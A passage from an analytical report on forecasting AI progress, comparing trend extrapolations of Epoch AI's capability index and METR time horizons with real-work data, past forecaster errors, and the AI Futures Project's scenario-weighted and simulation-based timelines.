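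Fable 5.2's place inside the band is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on 4 November, after drawing the band. It warns that scores may shift as new results come in, even for models whose own data have not changed. If the raw gap between the two pinned models changed by 10%, a model 23 points above GPT-5 would move by more than two points, which is farther than Fable 5.2 is from the edge of the band.

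The result also fits two explanations. Progress may still be 14 points a year, with Fable 5.2 an unusually good model near the top of the band. Or the yearly rate may have doubled in June, in which case a typical record-setter in the second week of November would have scored about 174, and Fable 5.2 would be an ordinary model. The second explanation fits the score better. Fable 5.2 also tied with a model from another company, which makes a fluke less likely, although the two models were scored on many of the same benchmarks and therefore share some errors.

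Five months of new data added a fourteenth point, Fable 5.2, which raises the yearly rate from 14.2 to about 15.5 points and the June 2029 forecast from 204.5 to about 210. That revision is larger than the ±4.8 points the textbook formula gave for the three-year forecast.

### Seven months or four

METR's extrapolation is the best known. Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and that the doubling time might have dropped to about four months in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at the time. Extending both rates from that model gives two predictions for the horizon of each later model.

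| Model | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 3 hours | 7 hours | about 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 4 hours | about 10 hours | about 16 hours |
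| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | about 6 hours | about 25 hours | about a working week |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee. The Mythos Preview figure, which is at the edge of what METR's old tasks could measure, comes from Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The GPT-6 Astra figure is less direct. It comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took it from a news report about the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November.

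Forecasts based on a seven-month doubling time were too low from the first model on, and the gap grew. They would have put a 40-hour horizon in spring 2028, about a year and a half after GPT-6 Astra reached it. The horizon grew from 59 minutes to 40 hours in under 19 months, doubling about every three and a half months, close to the 3.6 months Faisal reports for the new chart. Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time did not extend below five and a half months.

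Changes to the tasks don't explain the miss, because the 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 comes from the original suite and is already twice what the seven-month rate predicted. The four-month rate came much closer but still underpredicted. Extending the recent trend instead of the long one would have given forecasts within a factor of two throughout, but in March 2025 the recent trend covered only about a year of models, and using the longer window seemed reasonable.

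### Forecasters against the trend

Most judgment-based forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by different groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Todd, what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

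Todd also took part in a forecasting panel from August 2025, which allows some comparisons in numbers.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd, above most others) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
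| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd says the forecasts were too slow partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Many of them were therefore about halfway between the old rate and the new one. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. By the end of 2026, that would grow to 2.3 hours at the old rate of doubling every seven months, or 11.6 hours at the new rate of doubling every four months. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 5.1 hours, near Todd's forecast of 6. Most forecasters expected 3 hours, which is close to what a return to the old rate would give.

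The second reason is that Todd had treated a move from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%. On a steady trend, it is about the same size as a move from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers. The S-curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index works this way. Extending raw percentages in a straight line therefore gives forecasts that are far too low on any hard benchmark that models have just begun to solve. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

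Many of the forecasters Todd scored would have done better by extending the recent trend on the right scale, a rule available to them at the time. This is not a controlled comparison of experts and trend lines, because Todd did not score a trend line alongside the people. Judgment was more accurate than a naive reading of benchmarks when it came to the economy, where Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

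The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries.

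*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply, erred the other way by predicting progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The February figure averaged the predictions by category, and counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

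### Abilities that no trend contained

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, explains why extrapolation in general might underestimate progress. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepts trend lines for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level, but sees a problem with using them for tasks models cannot do at all. A forecaster who starts from present abilities tends to imagine cheaper and better versions of them and miss the new ones.

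The history Erdil cites reflects especially badly on economists. In 2013, Frey and Osborne argued that computers could perform only tasks whose rules a programmer could write out, but deep learning then removed that requirement. The next framing treated AI as a machine for making predictions, which described the systems of the mid-2010s well but left out text and image generation. A 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

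Erdil's most recent example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of work that language models could affect, assumes that automating 23% of it would be profitable, and applies cost savings of about 15%. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for improved versions of today's language models, but doesn't expect AI to remain limited to those for ten years.

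The September 2024 backtest is a small example of the same thing. Reasoning models introduced a way of improving that no earlier score reflected. A benchmark on which every model scores near zero hardly affects any model's capability estimate, so new abilities enter the index's trend only once they have begun to appear.

Erdil instead reasons from the difficulty of the task, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. Computers can already match rough estimates of the brain's computation and its lifetime of data, so the missing part is the algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding it would take between the computation spent on AI so far, at most 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper bound from evolution, with every power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to allow for errors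 in the model, which gives a floor of 10% for human-level AI by 2030. A missing benchmark would not affect this estimate, but nobody can backtest it, and it depends mostly on the upper bound.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" extended the growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency until they reached the amount of computation that human-level AI might need. It estimated that amount with a weighted average of five guesses based on biology. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with getting the importance of computing power right when most of its critics did not, but its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

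### From the score to the work

By contrast, the technology writer Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what AI does on real research tasks, and that the gap is growing.

The evidence is internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI published month-by-month success rates for tasks of different lengths in September and updated them in November, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. Naam read off the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, and raised the OpenAI result to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The comparison figures are METR horizons converted from models' index scores, at about five points per doubling of the horizon.

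| Company | 80% horizon on real tasks | Horizon implied by the index | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

The ratios are Naam's, and the implied horizons follow from them. The *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. Naam estimates that an experienced insider could be up to ten times faster. Since the company data concern work that insiders do, a tenfold correction would still leave the extrapolations three or four times too long. Another part of the gap comes from applying the conversion to models well beyond those used to establish it. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours,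 for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure rather than 33 times.

The 80% threshold also affects the comparison. OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably about two or three hours. METR's is a working week, 13 to 20 times longer. Lowering the threshold from 80% to about 50% lengthens the horizon roughly tenfold on OpenAI's real tasks, but only fourfold for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Task length seems to matter less for success on real work than on benchmarks. A vague request or missing context can make a ten-minute job fail as easily as a three-hour one.

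A time horizon is valid only for the kind of task it was measured on. METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and how often models succeeded, although pay should roughly track an engineer's hours. The same note reports that horizons for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. This variation helps explain a puzzle that Epoch AI raised when models reached one-hour horizons, which is that people still write emails even though most take less than an hour.

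Naam's second claim, that the gap is widening, matters more for forecasting, because a constant gap delays the trend without changing its slope. Naam grants that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, and a 33-fold gap is five, or about a year and a half at the current pace. Before these data came out, Todd had cited a METR finding that supports a constant gap. Messier tasks were harder for models, but models improved on them at a similar rate.

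Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. But METR's trend implies only about one doubling in four months, and the size of Naam's corrections is uncertain. Researchers may also give harder jobs to better models, so the success rate at a given task length could stay flat while the models improve. The data are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate current ability on real research, but weak evidence about how fast that ability is improving. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing nothing comparable.

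METR's November tasks give similar evidence about the level of AI capability. Models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tasks, was not surprised by the result.

The index can also miss differences between models with equal scores. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied at the top, so a trend of 14 index points a year places them at the same date. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, and Astra's average grade was 65%, 17 points lower than Fable's. thezvi also found mostly negative user reactions to Astra, including complaints that it misjudges what people want, but strong praise from people using it for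 mathematics.

If developers trained harder towards the benchmarks each year, the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work would also widen, and a backtest on scores would not reveal it. Detecting it requires repeated measurements on the same kind of real task, graded by people who need the result. OpenAI's monthly series is one of the few that exist.

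## Putting the drivers into the forecast

The worst past misses happened because the yearly rate changed, which an interval around a fixed line doesn't account for. A forecaster can account for a changing rate by assigning probabilities to several possible rates and combining the resulting forecasts.

### Spread within scenarios and between them

The rule for combining them is the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of an error. If Y is the future score and S is the scenario that comes true,

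Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

E stands for an average weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. E[Var(Y | S)] is the spread within scenarios, the error that would remain if the forecaster knew which scenario was coming. Var(E[Y | S]) is the spread between scenarios, which depends on how far apart their central forecasts are.

Here is an example for the three years from June 2026, when the fitted line stood at 162 points.

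| Scenario | Yearly rate | Weight | Gain in three years | Score in June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows | 7 | 0.2 | 21 | 183 |
| Same pace | 14 | 0.5 | 43 | 205 |
| AI speeds up research | 27 | 0.3 | 81 | 243 |

The slow rate is half the fitted one, which is about what Ho and colleagues' equation gives if compute growth halves and algorithmic progress slows with it. The fast rate is 1.9 times the fitted one, which is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. The weights are illustrative.

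The average gain is 0.2 × 21 + 0.5 × 43 + 0.3 × 81 = 50 points, and the two parts of the variance are:

between scenarios = 0.2 × (21 − 50)² + 0.5 × (43 − 50)² + 0.3 × (81 − 50)² = 481

within scenarios = (4.8 / 1.796)² = 7

The second line converts the textbook margin of ±4.8 points back to a variance. The choice of scenario accounts for 98.5% of the total variance, so removing the statistical error would lower the standard deviation only from 22.1 points to 21.9.

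If the random walk replaces the straight line, it contributes only about a quarter of the variance, even with its margin of ±24 points. Much of that quarter comes from uncertainty about the drift, which the scenarios already cover. If we count only the future shocks, the random walk's share falls to 12%.

The average forecast, 212 points, is a poor headline figure because it lies outside the 90% interval of every scenario. The combined 90% range runs from about 181 to 246 points, but it includes almost no probability between 190 and 198 or between 212 and 235. Readers learn more from the three forecasts and their weights than from one number with a margin.

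The scenarios could also overlap. If compute growth halved while AI kept algorithms improving as fast as METR's estimate implies, Ho and colleagues' equation would give about 22 points a year.

### When the statistical interval still matters

Changing the weights moves the centre of the forecast a good deal but hardly changes the balance between the two parts. Weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 lower the average gain to 38 points, and the statistical share is 2%. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the share is 4%. The two parts would be equal only if the forecaster were more than 99% sure that the pace would hold.

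The forecast horizon matters far more. The gap between scenarios widens in proportion to time, so the variance it adds grows with the square of time, while the scatter of new models stays the same.

| Time after June 2026 | Standard deviation between scenarios | Statistical share, textbook interval | Statistical share, Epoch AI's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 points | 82% | 94% |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 36% | 69% |
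| 6 months | 3.7 | 13% | 40% |
| 1 year | 7.3 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 years | 21.9 | 1.5% | 7% |

Epoch AI ends its band on 1 January 2027, so the last two rows assume that it keeps widening by about 4 points a year. With that band, the statistical error and the choice of scenario matter equally after about five months.

The weights can then be updated as new models are scored. In mid-November 2026 the three rates implied scores of about 165, 168 and 173.5, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of that score in its scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With errors as large as the upper half of Epoch AI's band, the weights become 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62. The narrower textbook errors would put a weight of 0.99 on the fast scenario after a single model, which is far too confident. A score from 2026 gives little information about a compute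 slowdown that would probably start in 2028, so the slow scenario should get more than 0.03 in a forecast for 2029.

### Averaging several curves

Forecasters who would rather not invent scenario weights can take weights from past accuracy. They backtest each candidate curve and weight it by the inverse of its squared error:

weight of a curve = (1 / its error²) / (sum of 1 / error² over all curves)

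The method takes the scores, a list of curves and a backtest horizon, and returns one blended distribution. For example, two curves with typical errors of 2.0 and 2.4 points get weights of 59% and 41%. The law of total variance applies again, with curves in place of scenarios. In an equal blend of the straight line and the quadratic for June 2029, two thirds of the variance comes from within the curves, and almost all of that share comes from the quadratic's wide interval.

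Epoch AI could derive such weights from its April 2026 comparison of eight curves, but it did not average the curves. Its backtest on the index began in June 2024, which leaves only three non-overlapping six-month periods, so any weights would rest on very little evidence. None of the eight curves includes compute or AI research as a variable, so a slowdown in compute would cause errors in all eight forecasts at once.

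### Wider intervals and damped trends

Another method keeps the straight line but widens its interval by whatever factor would have made it contain 90% of past errors in backtests. In Farmer and Lafond's backtests, intervals needed to be about 1.4 times as wide. The line fitted up to June 2024 missed GPT-5 by 19 points, 3.8 times its margin of 5. Multiplying the June 2029 margin of ±4.8 points by 3.8 would give ±18.

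The right multiplier for AI is hard to choose, because the next backtest, which covered only reasoning models, needed no stretching. A stretched interval is also symmetrical, but the misses were mostly on the low side. Stretching the interval protects only against surprises about as large as the earlier ones.

Damping changes the centre of the forecast instead. Each year's gain is a fixed fraction φ of the gain the year before:

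gain over h years = b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With b = 14.2 and φ = 0.8, the next three years add 11.4, 9.1 and 7.3 points. This lowers the June 2029 forecast from 204.5 to 190, and the index eventually levels off near 219. Damping suits series such as sales, where growth usually fades.

Damping the trend would have made most past AI forecasts worse, because they were already too low. It also slows the trend immediately, although the evidence for slower compute growth mostly concerns 2028 onwards. We can't get a useful φ from the data, because the 13 scores bend slightly upwards and a fit would push φ to 1, which gives the straight line again.

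### Simulating the drivers

The remaining method models what causes the trend. Whitfill and colleagues offer a simple version as a web app, in which a user enters a path for compute, in operations or dollars, and gets the corresponding path for METR's time horizon. The app leaves out AI's own contribution to research.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes both drivers in a much larger model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the current design, which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This version put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model did.

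The central quantity is again effective compute, and the simulation works as a loop:

1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do.
2. AI and human labour together determine how much faster coding gets done, which is the coding uplift.
3. Faster coding, together with compute for experiments and AI's skill at choosing them (its "research taste"), speeds up algorithmic progress.
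4. Better algorithms raise effective compute, and the loop repeats.

The inputs are projections of compute and staff, plus estimates for many parameters, most of them entered as ranges. Many runs with different draws from those ranges produce a distribution of dates.

The straight line is one of these inputs. In the August 2026 version, AI Futures Project sets the index at 161 points, rising 15 a year, and the simulation changes the slope from there. That version also fixed a double count that made the forecast dates too early. The older code treated today's pace as what humans alone would achieve, although AI already contributes to it. Better algorithms now raise capability in the simulation only once a company has trained a new model with them, which makes very fast acceleration less likely.

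### From time horizons to uplift

The original version used METR's time horizon only to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder would need. The forecaster picked a horizon long enough for an Automated Coder and read the compute requirement off the trend of horizons against effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe two big weaknesses of this method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before.

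They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 index points. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates coding uplift. A simplified version of it needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, uplift at the milestone at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

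The result depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. With the other two numbers unchanged, starting at 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and starting at 4 gives September 2027.

Each of the three people weights the three methods and then adjusts the model's output by judgment. In August they gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

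| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model, yet their median dates span more than two years and their 90% dates span forty years. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

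### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to a larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the assessment to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

The group kept the model but discarded every simulated path that did not match the 1.7. In the remaining paths, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff, is February 2027. The median is later if the paths must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, uplift and automation levels gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo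 gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Discarding paths is sound if the model is right and the 1.7 is accurate. But an observation with a probability under 4% casts doubt on the model, and the surviving paths are extreme ones. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3, which would put AI's contribution at roughly 1.2 to 2.5. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites a sceptic of such scenarios who thinks the heavily redacted METR report leaves out too much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

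### Assumptions the data do not settle

The model had already drawn criticism for its sensitivity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the December 2025 version. Changing one of them, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Moss's comparison of curves suggests that METR's data cannot determine this parameter's value. METR's alternative model has eight parameters, which makes it easier to check but doesn't make its date right.

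Switching to uplift makes the forecast depend less on that parameter but more on surveys in which people estimate their own gains. The three methods gave similar dates in August, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the end points for all three, and they concede they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

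Naam finds a gap between benchmarks and real work, so a forecasting model calibrated on benchmarks would predict milestones too early.

The forecasts have also moved a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 in December 2025 to mid-2028 in April 2026. By August it was November 2027. A simulation makes its assumptions visible and shows which ones matter, but its range of dates is only as reliable as the input ranges people choose.

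### What a forecast should state

Readers need five facts to interpret a forecast, whichever method the forecaster uses. The examples below are for the straight line through the 13 models.

| What to state | Example | What difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Data cut-off | Epoch AI's index on 1 September 2026 | adding Claude Fable 5.2 raises the June 2029 forecast by about 5 points |
| Fitting window | record-setting models, September 2024 to June 2026 | using only the last seven models raises it by 13 points |
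| Kind of interval | 90% prediction interval for a new record-setter | for June 2026, ±2.3 points, against ±1.0 for the line itself |
| Horizon | 9 June 2029, three years past the last model | ±4.8 points, against ±2.6 for January 2027 |
| Drivers | compute and AI's help with research keep adding as much each year as before | 183 to 243 points across the three scenarios |

The cut-off should include the version of the index, because in November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Epoch AI's September table is a good example to follow for the horizon, since it marks every date after the last fitted model as beyond the fitted range.

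Forecasters most often leave out the drivers. The AI Futures Project had not said clearly whether its dates allowed for government limits on AI, and some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. Since August it has stated that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a law that slowed development would not prove the dates wrong.

Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how a timeline changes under different investment or diplomatic choices. They also want institutions independent of the AI companies to test the assumptions of influential models. Conditional forecasts make this easier because they state their assumptions. For example, a forecast of "about 183 points in June 2029 if compute growth halves and algorithmic progress slows with it" can be checked against both the score and the growth of compute.
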